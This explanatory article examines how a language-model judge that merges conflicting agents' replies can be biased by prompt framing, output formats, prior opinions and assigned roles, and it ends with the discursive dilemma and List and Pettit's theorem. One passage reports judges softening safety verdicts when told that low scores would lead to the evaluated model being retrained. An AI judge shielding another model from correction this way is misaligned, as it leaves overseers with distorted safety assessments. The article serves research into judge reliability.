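# How a synthesising judge's framing can bias the merged answer when AI agents disagree

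## What does a synthesising judge do, and when is it biased?

A synthesising judge is a language model that reads several other language models' replies to one question and writes a single answer from them. The other models are called agents, and they may be products from different companies or copies of one model with different instructions. Developers build systems this way because models know different things and make different mistakes, and because a user usually wants one reply. Researchers also call the judge an aggregator, a synthesiser, a meta-judge or a chairman. An input is an agent's reply as the judge receives it, and the merged answer is the text the judge returns.

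The judge mostly edits when the inputs agree, but when they conflict it has to decide what the conflict is about, which points matter and how firmly to word the result. It can favour one side in each of these decisions without adding any facts, and a user who sees only the merged answer cannot tell whether it has done so.

In *AgentCDM*, a method for training such judges, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues formalise the process in two steps. Each agent *i* receives the user's query *s* and samples a candidate answer from its own policy, *a*ᵢ ~ πᵢ(· | *s*). A decision agent then receives the history *H* = {*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ} and samples the final answer, *a*_D ~ π_D(· | *H*). The final answer need not match any of the candidates or follow the one that most agents gave. Because the judge samples, the same history can yield different merged answers on different runs. The notation defines *H* as a set,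 which has no order, labels or instructions. The prompt that a real judge reads has all three, and much of what can bias the judge comes from them.

### Counting, selecting and writing

A system can combine conflicting replies by counting votes, by selecting one reply, or by writing a new one.

Vote counting compares the agents' final answers and returns the most common one. It takes little compute and is easy to check, but it ignores the reasoning, so a good answer loses if few agents give it. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, measured this loss on 220 competition mathematics problems. They formed groups of three small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and aimed for three solutions from each model. On average, at least one solution was correct for 83.6% of the problems, but the majority answer was correct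 for only 72.2%, so voting missed an available correct answer on roughly one problem in nine.

The rule for ending a discussion can also change the results a lot, even though it adds no information about the question. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran discussions among three agents, all on the model Llama 3 8B, and changed only this rule. They tried four voting rules and three consensus rules, under which agents keep discussing until enough of them accept one solution. On a set of murder mysteries, the voting rules averaged 54.8% accuracy and the consensus rules 28.4%. On a hard general-knowledge exam, consensus did better, with 36.0% against 31.1% for voting. Under one of the voting rules, approval voting, agents could endorse as many solutions as they liked, and they endorsed so many that 59% of the discussions ended without a decision. The model is small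 and the samples were limited, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to stronger systems.

Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers. It doesn't work for biographies, because two correct ones will usually be worded differently. In selection, a judge instead reads the full replies and returns one unchanged. The judge can choose a reply that only one agent supports if its reasoning is better. Readers can tell which agent wrote the chosen reply and compare it with the rejected ones.

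A writing judge composes fresh text from all the inputs. Zhao and colleagues argue for having such a decider because the user needs one clear response and a vote cannot reconcile replies that contradict or complete each other. But they also call the arrangement "dictatorial", since everything rests on the judgement of one model, which typically receives a loose request for a verdict and no procedure for resolving contradictions. They tested the arrangement on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the results varied by model. With Qwen-2-72B, a decider that read the other agents' analyses reached 72.1%, against 68.6% for a plurality vote. With the much smaller Mistral-7B, it reached 50.9%, against 59.9% for the vote and 59.4% for one agent alone. A multiple-choice decider only picks a letter, so these results don't capture the extra freedom a judge has when it writes prose.

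### Debate, Mixture-of-Agents and llm-council

Three well-known designs use these ways of combining, often more than one at a time.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of debate with no separate judge. Several copies of a model answer independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answers that there are 225 gems in total, and the other answers 595, which is correct. After reading the other solution, the mistaken agent changes its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. With three agents and two rounds, debate reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. On school mathematics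 the gap was smaller, 85.0% to 81.0%, and within the margins of error.

In a debate without a judge, each agent does some of a judge's work when it reads conflicting replies and writes a new one. Du and colleagues found that wording the prompts for this step to make agents slower to abandon their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. For debates with many agents, they also had ChatGPT condense the other agents' replies into one summary before each revision, because the full replies were too long to fit. The summariser therefore acts as a synthesising judge, even though the design appears to have no judge. The debates usually ended in agreement, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

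Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arrange models in layers. "Proposer" models answer the question, each model in the next layer reads all of those answers and writes an improved one, and after the last layer a single "aggregator" writes the final text. The prompt instructs the aggregator to synthesise the responses into "a single, high-quality response" and includes a warning that some of the material may be biased or incorrect. It includes no instruction to report where the responses disagreed or to explain why one was left out, so an aggregator can drop an objection without mentioning it and still follow the prompt.

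The choice of aggregator changes the result even when the proposers stay the same. Wang and colleagues kept six proposers, swapped the model that merged their answers, and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4-based evaluator compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The win rate ranged from 41.5% with dbrx-instruct as aggregator to 61.3% with Qwen1.5-110B. Much of that spread may reflect writing ability rather than bias towards any side. In one example that comes closer to bias, Qwen1.5-110B merged six replies to a question about the song "Smooth", including its own, and drew heavily on its own material, though it also took points from two other models. This single example doesn't show how often that happens.

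Andrej Karpathy published llm-council in November 2025 as a weekend project. In his description, reprinted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), several models answer a query, review and rank each other's work, and then "a Chairman LLM produces the final response". VentureBeat reports that the default models are GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, with Gemini 3 as chairman. The reviewers rank the replies without seeing which model wrote them, and the chairman receives the query, the replies and the rankings.

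The council thus includes a selection step, but the resulting ranking is only one of the inputs the chairman receives and does not bind its answer. Some versions of the design also tell the chairman which model wrote each reply. A design document for the software framework Nous analyses a fork (a modified copy) of the code in which reviewers see "Response A" and "Response B", while the chairman's prompt lists each reply under its model's name. The documentation of Swarms' *LLM Council*, another framework inspired by Karpathy's, describes the same arrangement. The designers introduced anonymity to prevent favouritism, but these versions remove it for the chairman, the model with the most control over the final text.

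The evidence conflicts on whether writing a new answer gives better results than selecting one. Wang and colleagues had the same model, Qwen1.5-110B, do each, and writing did clearly better than picking the best proposal. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) found the reverse in *When Agents Disagree*. They gave 42 tasks, from debugging to ethics, to a team of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and combined the replies in each of the three ways. A panel of models then compared every result with one reply from Claude Opus working alone, so a win rate of 0.5 means parity with that single reply. Because the panel had also done the selecting, they repeated the comparison with judges that had taken no part.

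| Way of combining | Win rate, original panel | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting one reply | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Counting the agents' votes for the best reply | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Writing a new answer | 0.179 | 0.312 |

Maryanskyy and colleagues' explanation is that selection keeps the best reply intact while synthesis averages it with the rest. Their model uses a selector quality *s*, which is 0 for a random choice and 1 for a perfect one. The expected quality of the output is *s* times the quality of the best reply plus (1 − *s*) times the average quality. The model assumes that a judge that blends everything has an *s* near 0, and the experiment does not isolate this assumption. Three models did the selecting, but only Claude Sonnet wrote the synthesis, in one round. Its text was then compared with a reply from Claude Opus, a stronger model of the same family, so some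 of the deficit may be due to Sonnet rather than to synthesis. Still, the ordering held when the judges were changed, which is reasonable evidence that a merged answer can be worse than the replies that went into it.

### What only a writing judge decides

A vote counter decides which answers match, and a selecting judge decides which reply is best. A judge that writes a merged answer makes further decisions, but seldom presents them as decisions in its output.

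A synthesising judge first decides what the question means. "Should we release this version on Friday?" can be about whether the software works, how much risk the company accepts, or whether Friday is a firm date. A judge that only selects a reply keeps that agent's interpretation, but one that writes its own answer can adopt an interpretation that no agent had.

The judge also decides which claims are the same. A claim is the smallest self-contained statement in an input that a reader can trace into the merged answer. If one agent writes that a particular payment test failed twice and another writes that the test suite is sometimes unreliable, a judge may merge both into "some test instability remains". That sentence is defensible, but it omits the specific failure. This step strongly affects what happens to details that only one agent supplied.

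The judge then decides which conflicts matter, because replies always contain many small differences and a readable answer can't report them all. It treats some as disagreements to resolve and others as variations in emphasis. It doesn't have to rebut an objection that it treats as a variation in emphasis.

Finally, the judge chooses how confidently to word the answer. It can merge the same reviews into "the release is safe", "the release appears safe" or "most reviewers considered the release safe", but only the last shows that reviewers disagreed.

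These decisions depend on framing, which is the way the judge's task and the disagreement are presented. Framing includes the wording of the question, the sub-questions and the outputs the judge is allowed to give.

### An invented example: the software release

In an invented case, a company asks four agents whether to release a new version of its payment app. Agent A recommends release because the developers have closed every bug on the blocking list. Agent B recommends it because the team can return to the old version within ten minutes. Agent C recommends it because customers are waiting for a fix in the new version. Agent D objects because an automated test that cancels a payment halfway failed twice last night, leaving the test customer charged, and nobody has explained why.

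Two judges run on the same model and receive the same four replies. The first is told to state the common ground and give a recommendation. It finds that the agents broadly trust the release process but differ in their caution, and it recommends "Release with monitoring." The second is told to state the unresolved risks and give a recommendation. It finds that one reply raises an open technical problem that the others don't address, so it recommends "Hold until the test is explained."

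Neither judge invented a fact about the software. The judge asked for common ground focused on the agreement and treated D's objection as a degree of caution. The judge asked for unresolved risks focused on the failed test and treated the three recommendations as background. The phrase "with monitoring" reads like a concession to D, but no agent proposed monitoring, and it answers D's objection only if it would detect that a customer had been wrongly charged.

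### Bias as a counterfactual

A synthesising judge is biased if changing something that carries no evidence about the question also changes its merged answer. The company got different recommendations from its two runs, although the question and everything known about the software were the same. Only the instruction differed, and it contained no information about whether the payment code works.

In work on algorithmic discrimination, *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Research on language models as judges applies this idea to text. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) considers a judge that gives an answer *x* a score *s*(*x*), and a transformation *T* that changes the answer's surface but keeps its facts and logic. An unbiased judge gives both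 versions the same average score over repeated runs: E[*s*(*T*(*x*))] = E[*s*(*x*)]. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) sets a standard of "cue invariance", which requires both the judge's decision and its explanation to stay the same when non-evidential cues change and the evidence does not. Including the explanation matters because a model can justify its decision persuasively by citing features that played no part in it.

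A merged answer is a text and not a score, so the comparison needs something measurable. Let *q* be the user's question, *A* the content of the inputs, and *c* a circumstance without evidential value. Let φ stand for the features of interest in the merged answer: what it recommends, which claims it keeps, how confident it is. The judge *J* is unbiased with respect to *c* if, for any two values *c* and *c*′,

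E[φ(*J*(*q*, *A*, *c*))] = E[φ(*J*(*q*, *A*, *c*′))].

The average accounts for random variation from sampling. A single changed recommendation is weak evidence, since the judge might have changed it on a second run of the identical prompt. When *c* is the order, repetition, style or source label of the inputs, the effect is called presentation bias.

Applying the definition takes some judgement, above all about what counts as evidence. An agent's name is irrelevant if all the agents are copies of one model, but it may be informative if one of them has a better record on the subject. The number of agents behind an answer is informative if they reached it independently, but much less so if they share the same errors. Bias also depends on what the judge was asked to do. A list of risks isn't biased for omitting the benefits if a manager asked only for risks. The fault in the release example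 is that both judges also answered the company's original question and gave different answers.

Invariance is also not enough, because a judge that returned "release with monitoring" for every set of inputs would pass the invariance test. A useful check also changes the evidence to see whether the answer changes. If someone deletes the failed test from D's reply and the judge returns the same recommendation in the same words, the failed test had no visible influence on the outcome, even if the merged answer acknowledges D's concerns.

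### When taking a side is not bias

A judge that sides with one party is often doing its job. Suppose Agent A had attached a log showing that D's test ran against last month's version and passes on the current one. The log would refute D's claim, and the judge would be right to reject that claim in a merged answer recommending release. The counterfactual test would show that the judge relied on evidence, because a sound judge would go back to treating the failure as open if the log were removed.

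A judge is not necessarily biased when it rejects a minority position, meaning an answer or claim that fewer agents support than a competing one. Many positions are in the minority because they are wrong, and a judge that protected every lone dissenter would spoil many correct majority answers. A wrong final answer doesn't show that the judge suppressed a correct one either, since every agent may have been wrong from the start. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), a study of systems in which several agents discuss a patient's case, records suppression only when a correct minority position appeared and the final step then kept the majority's answer.

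The judge may reject a refuted claim with a reason ("the failed test concerned an older version") or leave it out without comment. The recommendation may be equally sound in both cases, but when the claim is left out, a reader cannot tell whether the judge weighed it or overlooked it.

### Accuracy and fair coverage

Whether a judge treated a disagreement well also depends on whether the question has a right answer that someone can establish. Lee and colleagues' mathematics problems have such answers, so the judge should produce a correct merged answer as often as possible. Giving equal space to a correct solution and two mistaken ones would be a defect.

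Other questions have no answer key. When a city has a model summarise thousands of residents' comments on a new road, the summary should be judged on how fairly it covers their views, not on whether it identifies which residents are correct. It should present each substantial position, with its reasons, in a form that its holders would recognise, and claim no more agreement than the comments contain. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured something close to this by scoring how well model-written summaries represented minority opinions and other opinions. Minority opinions scored about 0.036 lower on average, and the gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model tested. With randomly drawn comparison groups, the gap was about 0.001. The 34 to 1 ratio between the average gaps is large partly because the random gap is so close to zero, so the presence of a shortfall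 in every model is more informative than the ratio.

People can disagree about what counts as fair coverage. A judge can give each view space in proportion to its number of supporters, which is the natural choice for a report on public opinion. Mentioning every distinct reason, however few people gave it, suits advice on a decision, where a single overlooked reason can be decisive.

The win rates that Wang and colleagues and Maryanskyy and colleagues report don't directly measure either standard. They measure which of two answers a model prefers, and a fluent answer that omits an awkward objection may well win. A model's preference can also differ from a user's. VentureBeat reports that the models in Karpathy's council ranked GPT-5.1 as the most insightful on the book chapters he was reading, while he found it too wordy and preferred Gemini. This is one user's impression, but the chairman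 receives the same kind of ranking.

Many practical questions need both standards. In the release example, whether the cancelled payment leaves a customer charged is a question of fact, and a merged answer that gets it wrong fails on accuracy whatever else it includes. How much risk of a wrong charge the company should accept to release a fix sooner is a question of priorities. Four agents can disagree about this without any of them being mistaken, and a merged answer that presents one agent's priorities as the group's finding fails on coverage even if every fact in it is true.

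## How do the judge's instructions and prior opinions tilt the merged answer?

The release example is fictional, so it can't show how strongly real models react when only their instructions change. Several experiments give some idea, but most study judges that return a verdict or a score, which is simpler than writing a merged answer.

### The wording of the question

A judge should reach the same conclusion whether the question is "Is this release safe?" or "Is this release unsafe?" In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of opposite questions about a text, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" The inconsistency rate is the share of texts on which a judge contradicts itself by answering yes to both questions or no to both.

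The judges assessed 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 1,000 texts for toxicity and 1,000 sentences for grammar. In a fourth task, jailbreak detection, they decided whether each of 300 replies to harmful requests gave usable help. The prompts had them reason step by step before answering. In the table, a positive leaning means that a model tended to answer yes whichever version it received, and the number in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters.

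| Judge | Average inconsistency | Leaning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.7% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.7% | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.2% | +1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| o4-mini | 7.6% | −0.9 |
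| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |

Every judge contradicted itself on some texts. The OpenAI models and the open models with at least 32 billion parameters did so on between 1 in 18 and 1 in 12 texts. Two of the smallest models contradicted themselves on more than 50% of texts, the rate expected from coin-flipping. Qwen 2.5 14B had a poor average because it contradicted itself on 70.9% of the texts in the toxicity task.

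A consistent judge answers yes half the time, because each pair of questions produces one yes and one no. All four Llama models leaned towards yes, all four OpenAI models leaned towards no, and the Qwen models went both ways. Hwang and colleagues treat this as a property of the model families, but apart from one small Qwen model, no leaning exceeds four points, and most are far smaller than the same model's inconsistency rate. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on two thirds of the texts but barely leaned either way, which suggests that its errors ran about equally in both directions. Knowing a judge's family therefore tells a developer very little about how it will react to a particular question.

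Inconsistency also varied by task. Averaged over all the judges, it was about 25% for jailbreak detection and truthfulness, and about 17% for toxicity and grammar.

One of Hwang and colleagues' examples suggests how the contradictions arise. The model being evaluated had written a phishing email at a user's request. Asked whether the reply provided usable guidance, the judge said yes and cited its misleading advice about changing credentials. Asked whether the reply avoided such guidance, the judge again said yes, on the grounds that it suggested changing passwords and contained no method for capturing them. Each question led the judge to a different feature of the same text. Four replies about a software release offer more features to choose from, so a judge looking for safety can cite the closed bugs and the ten-minute rollback, while a judge looking for danger can cite the failed payment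 test.

Hwang and colleagues also found that the models often defended their contradictory verdicts with flawed reasoning, so reading a verdict's explanation won't necessarily reveal the problem.

Not all of the inconsistency is bias towards a side. A model may misread a negative, and models that don't let users fix the randomness of their output can contradict themselves by chance. The experiment covers only negation, mainly in English, and GPT-5 was the newest model tested. *FramingQA* (2026) studies another kind of wording, in models that answer questions themselves. Its questions, from law, medicine, finance and robotics, name either the correct option or a wrong one. Among the nine models tested, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, a model could have high average accuracy but almost no robustness once the benchmark combined several phrasings.

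There is also evidence that the prompt matters less than the choice of model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared how 120 judge designs, with different models, prompts and rating scales, rated the sentiment and toxicity of texts. On a seven-point scale, the average bias of two designs differed by only 0.09 points for sentiment and 0.22 for toxicity. The choice of model had the largest effect, up to 0.39 and 0.53 points, and it determined the direction of the bias. These were ordinary design options, and questions written to pull in opposite directions may well have larger effects. Even so, a developer who tests five wordings on one model has probably not tested the larger source of variation.

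### The answers a prompt allows

A prompt also defines what the judge may return, which can rule out some outcomes before the judge reads any replies. Three published systems show how much their output formats differ.

In *MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents write several drafts from one plan, including one from a sceptical viewpoint and one centred on data, and a synthesiser merges them. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one agent argues for an answer, a second criticises the argument, and a synthesiser then decides. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a "consensus judge" checks whether the agents agree, and a moderator chooses the answer if they don't.

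| Prompt | Required output | Treatment of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, synthesiser | One "consensus draft" | "state them objectively, or choose the side with stronger evidence" |
| Keramati and colleagues, synthesiser | "a single final answer" | Decide from the transcript, without new arguments or evidence |
| *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, moderator | A final answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 | Choose the most likely answer |

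Yao and colleagues' prompt is the most permissive. It tells the judge to list the points all the drafts agree on, the contradictions between them, and any valuable point that only one draft contains, and to produce a consensus draft. The judge may describe a contradiction as open or pick the better-supported side, and if it picks a side, the prompt doesn't require it to record the losing side or why that side lost. Two runs could therefore treat the same conflict in opposite ways and both comply. The judge also decides whether a point from a single draft is "valuable". Agent D's failed payment test would have to pass this check, while a point in all the drafts would count as consensus. The prompt gives the judge no way to report that the drafts support no answer.

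The synthesiser in MAVEN receives the plan and the drafts, but its prompt has no place for the user's question. The prompt requires it to respond fully to the plan. If an earlier agent had turned "Should we release on Friday?" into a plan for a safe Friday release, an objection to releasing at all would answer a question that the synthesiser never received. (Dividing a question into parts can affect the outcome in other ways too, which the next section covers.)

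MAVEN has a separate judge that can later accept the merged draft, reject it or order a new plan, but this judge has no direct way to detect a true statement that the synthesiser dropped. According to the published prompt, it receives the plan, the merged draft and a report that checks questions about the draft, but not the original drafts. It can still correct a false statement that the synthesiser kept.

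Keramati and colleagues restrict the judge much more, in ways that depend on the task. For factual questions, the judge has to select one of the candidate answers discussed and justify the choice in one sentence. It can't declare a tie or find that the evidence leaves the question open. The ban on new evidence is a sensible protection against invented facts, but together with the forced choice, it prevents the judge from correcting an error that both agents share.

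In essay scoring, the prompts forbid the first agent to discuss weaknesses, the second to discuss strengths, and both to suggest a score, so the judge alone chooses the whole number it returns. In mathematics, the judge's prompt contains a line that favours one agent: "If the Verifier identified an error, incorporate the corrected derivation." No matching line covers the case in which the Verifier is mistaken. A careful judge might take "identified" to mean "correctly identified", but a less careful one would read the line as an instruction to side with the Verifier. Keramati and colleagues analyse the two debating agents' reasoning but not the judge's, so they don't measure whether this line has any effect.

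The third system applies a strict test for disagreement but leaves the disagreement out of the final answer. The consensus judge accepts agreement only if all the answers are equivalent, and it must treat a different date or a partial overlap as disagreement. The moderator then returns a short answer with a confidence score. A score of 60 could mean that two of three agents agreed, or that all three gave different answers and the moderator picked the most plausible. For the software release, the moderator would return something like "Release, 70", which omits the failed test and any mention of an objection.

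These limits follow from the wording of the prompts, and a model may ignore them and add a caveat. But a developer can't rely on that, especially if a program reads only the final answer. Even a judge that is allowed to report a conflict may not do so, since the same prompt may present consensus as the goal.

### The judge's own opinion

Even with balanced instructions, a judge may lean towards one answer before it reads any of the agents' replies. This prior opinion is hardest to detect on contested questions, because they have no answer key.

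Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions that each have two defensible answers. Some are moral dilemmas, and others concern politics, unsolved scientific problems or matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where a dataset included human answers, they generally dropped questions on which more than 70% of people chose the same side. They then tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two Llama models and Mistral 7B in three roles.

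As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As a judge, it read two replies of up to 100 words, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model. It either compared the two, with a tie allowed, or scored each separately from 0 to 10. In the debate role, two copies argued over several turns and a third decided who had won. The researchers swapped the order of the two sides in half the cases to limit the effect of order, and ran the judging three times.

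The models were fairly neutral when answering questions, but all five were much more likely to take a side when judging or debating. A developer who has seen a model give balanced answers to political questions can't assume that it will stay balanced when it compares two political arguments.

Part of the difference may come from how each role expresses neutrality. An answerer can choose the word "debatable", while a judge that scores two replies separately presumably has to give both the same score. The available options also affect answerers. When Radharapu and colleagues gave GPT-4o no explicit neutral option in a preliminary test, it often picked a side, so they offered one in every role. A prompt that requires a single final answer removes that option.

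It's less clear that the judges took sides because of their opinions. Their instructions were to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so a judge could prefer the better argument without preferring its conclusion. Radharapu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by replacing the full replies with single words such as "Yes" and "No". The judge gave these very low scores and became extremely neutral, which suggests that its preferences came from the arguments rather than the bare conclusions. But a copy of the same model had written the arguments, and it may have written more persuasive ones for the side it favoured. If so, the model's opinion would still affect the verdict through those arguments.

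The debates provide better evidence of a prior opinion's effect, because judges tended to keep their initial stance regardless of which models were debating. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing non-expert humans with AI judges ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, so most of the AI judges were weaker than the model they were judging. A system that uses a cheap model to merge the work of expensive ones has the same imbalance.

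A synthesising judge reads rival positions, like the judges in Radharapu and colleagues' study, and then writes an answer, like the study's answerers. The results don't show which role's behaviour would dominate. Developers can check their own system by asking the judge the question before it has seen any replies and recording its answer. If the merged answer matches that first answer even after someone reverses the evidence in the replies, the judge is probably using the agents' work to support a view it already had.

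### Strict and lenient roles

Developers can also give a model an opinion by assigning it an attitude. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired a "strict" and a "lenient" copy of the same model to score texts from 1 to 5. Each copy first scored alone, then read the other's scores and reasons and revised its own scores over four further rounds. The final score was the plain average of the two. The study tested six models of modest size on 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries, all with human scores for comparison.

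| Method | Essays, mean score | Summaries, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| One judge, standard prompt | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| One lenient judge | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Strict and lenient judges after discussion | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Two neutral judges after discussion | 3.25 | 3.96 |

If the lenient and strict attitudes had balanced out, the pair would have averaged about 3.15 on the essays and 3.95 on the summaries. The actual averages were 0.25 and 0.12 points lower, about 80% and 70% of the way from the lenient score to the strict one. The typical distance from the human scores (the root-mean-square error) rose from 0.64 for a single judge to 0.94 for the pair on the essays, and from 0.68 to 0.81 on the summaries. Two neutral judges who held the same kind of discussion had errors of 0.73 and 0.69, close to the single judge's, so the roles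 added more error than the discussion did.

Song and colleagues conclude that the strict attitude dominates. They estimate the lenient prompt's effect at about a tenth of the strict prompt's, but that estimate uses the human scores as the baseline for both. Compared with the single judge using the standard prompt, the lenient prompt raised the essay scores by 0.23 and the strict prompt lowered them by 0.61. For the summaries the two effects were almost equal, at 0.29 and 0.26, although the standard prompt for summaries already described the judge as "strict and consistent". The fall below the midpoint is the firmer finding because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

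The instructions for the revision rounds may explain part of the fall below the midpoint. For the essays, the strict judge "may raise" a score that was too harsh, while the lenient judge must lower any score it gave without evidence. For the summaries, one judge must raise scores that were too harsh and the other must lower scores that were too generous, and the fall was about half as large. This explanation is a conjecture, because the tasks also differ in language and subject, and Song and colleagues did not test the wording separately.

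The models also reacted very differently. During the essay discussions, Gemma-3-27B's average stayed between 3.50 and 3.57, close to the human mean, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 3.08 to 2.45. In a version with two different models, the error on the essays was 0.75 when Gemma-3-27B was strict and Qwen3.5-9B was lenient, and 1.14 when they swapped roles.

This system has no synthesising judge. It averages the final scores, which were already tilted. A perfectly fair judge merging such positions would still pass the tilt on, and an audit of the judge alone would find nothing wrong.

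### From verdicts to written answers

None of these studies keeps a set of agents' replies fixed and changes only the instructions given to a judge that writes the merged answer. The closest ones test judges that give verdicts. Hwang and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed the question. *Context Over Content* kept both fixed. It gave three judge models 1,520 responses, from clearly safe to openly harmful, and varied one sentence in the instructions, which described what the verdict would lead to. Over 18,240 judgments, the judges consistently softened their verdicts when that sentence warned that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained. The consequences of a verdict are not evidence of whether a response is harmful, so this is bias in the counterfactual sense.

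Instructions probably affect a judge that writes a merged answer, as they do one that gives a verdict, since both are the same kind of model reading the same kind of prompt. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, because a verdict and a merged answer can go wrong in different ways.

A slight bias in a yes-or-no judge either flips the verdict or has no visible effect, but a judge that writes an answer can also change it in smaller ways. It can keep the recommendation and move the failed payment test from the first paragraph to the last, or describe the failure more vaguely. Checking only the recommendation would miss both changes, so inconsistency rates for verdicts could understate the problem. They could also overstate it. When yes and no are closely balanced, a writing judge whose prompt allows it can say that the evidence conflicts, and a change of wording may then affect only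 the emphasis.

The inputs also differ. Hwang and colleagues' judges read a single text, with nobody to point out what they had overlooked. A synthesising judge asked "Is this release safe?" also receives D's reply, which states the case against. Opposing arguments might counteract a slanted question, or they might give the judge more material to support whichever answer the question suggests. None of the results above show which of these happens.

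A direct experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would save one set of conflicting replies and have the same judge merge it many times under each of several instructions, such as "state the common ground", "state the unresolved risks" and a neutral version. For each merged answer, they would record the recommendation, how confidently the judge worded it and what happened to each claim in the replies. Repeating the merges with the failed test deleted from D's reply would show whether the evidence or the instruction affects the judge more.

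## Can the choice of sub-questions decide the outcome?

A synthesising judge often breaks a question into parts before it merges the replies. It can report every agent's view on every part correctly and still determine the outcome, because the answer may depend on which parts it settles directly and which it infers from the others.

In another invented example, three agents assess whether a software release is safe. They all agree that it is safe if and only if the tests are adequate and the rollback (the return to the old version) works.

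| | Are the tests adequate? | Does the rollback work? | Is the release safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A judge that takes a majority vote on each condition finds 2 to 1 for the tests and 2 to 1 for the rollback, so it concludes that the release is safe. A judge that counts the agents' conclusions finds 2 to 1 for "not safe". No agent changed its view, and both judges reported the views accurately. The results differ because A and B form the majority on the tests while A and C form the majority on the rollback, so only A is in both majorities.

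Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It grew out of a puzzle about courts, the doctrinal paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces to Kornhauser and Sager in 1986. In the standard case, three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges' votes follow the same pattern as the three agents' votes.

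*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that the same thing can happen in any group that reasons from connected questions. In one example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if they believed the danger was serious, the guard was effective and the loss was bearable. A 2 to 1 majority accepts each condition, but every employee rejects one of the three, so all of them oppose the sacrifice. A judge that decided each condition by majority would recommend something that nobody in the group supports.

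### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers a group of at least two members and a set of yes-or-no propositions. The set includes two basic propositions *P* and *Q*, the combined proposition "*P* and *Q*", and its negation. In the release case, *P* is "the tests are adequate", *Q* is "the rollback works", and "*P* and *Q*" amounts to "the release is safe". An aggregation rule takes the propositions that each member accepts and returns the propositions that the group accepts. The theorem places three conditions on the rule:

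- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap views with one another, so nobody's views carry special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and the same pattern of support leads to the same verdict whatever the proposition is.

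The group's judgments must also be complete, consistent and deductively closed, as the members' judgments are. They are complete if the group accepts either each proposition in the set or its negation, and consistent if it never accepts both. They are deductively closed if the group accepts any proposition in the set if it follows logically from those the group has already accepted.

List and Pettit's theorem is that no aggregation rule satisfying universal domain, anonymity and systematicity generates complete, consistent and deductively closed collective judgments. Deductive closure is necessary because they define consistency narrowly, as never accepting both a proposition and its negation. A group can accept "the tests are adequate", "the rollback works" and "the release is not safe" and still be consistent in this sense. The contradiction only appears when the group also accepts what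 follows from these judgments.

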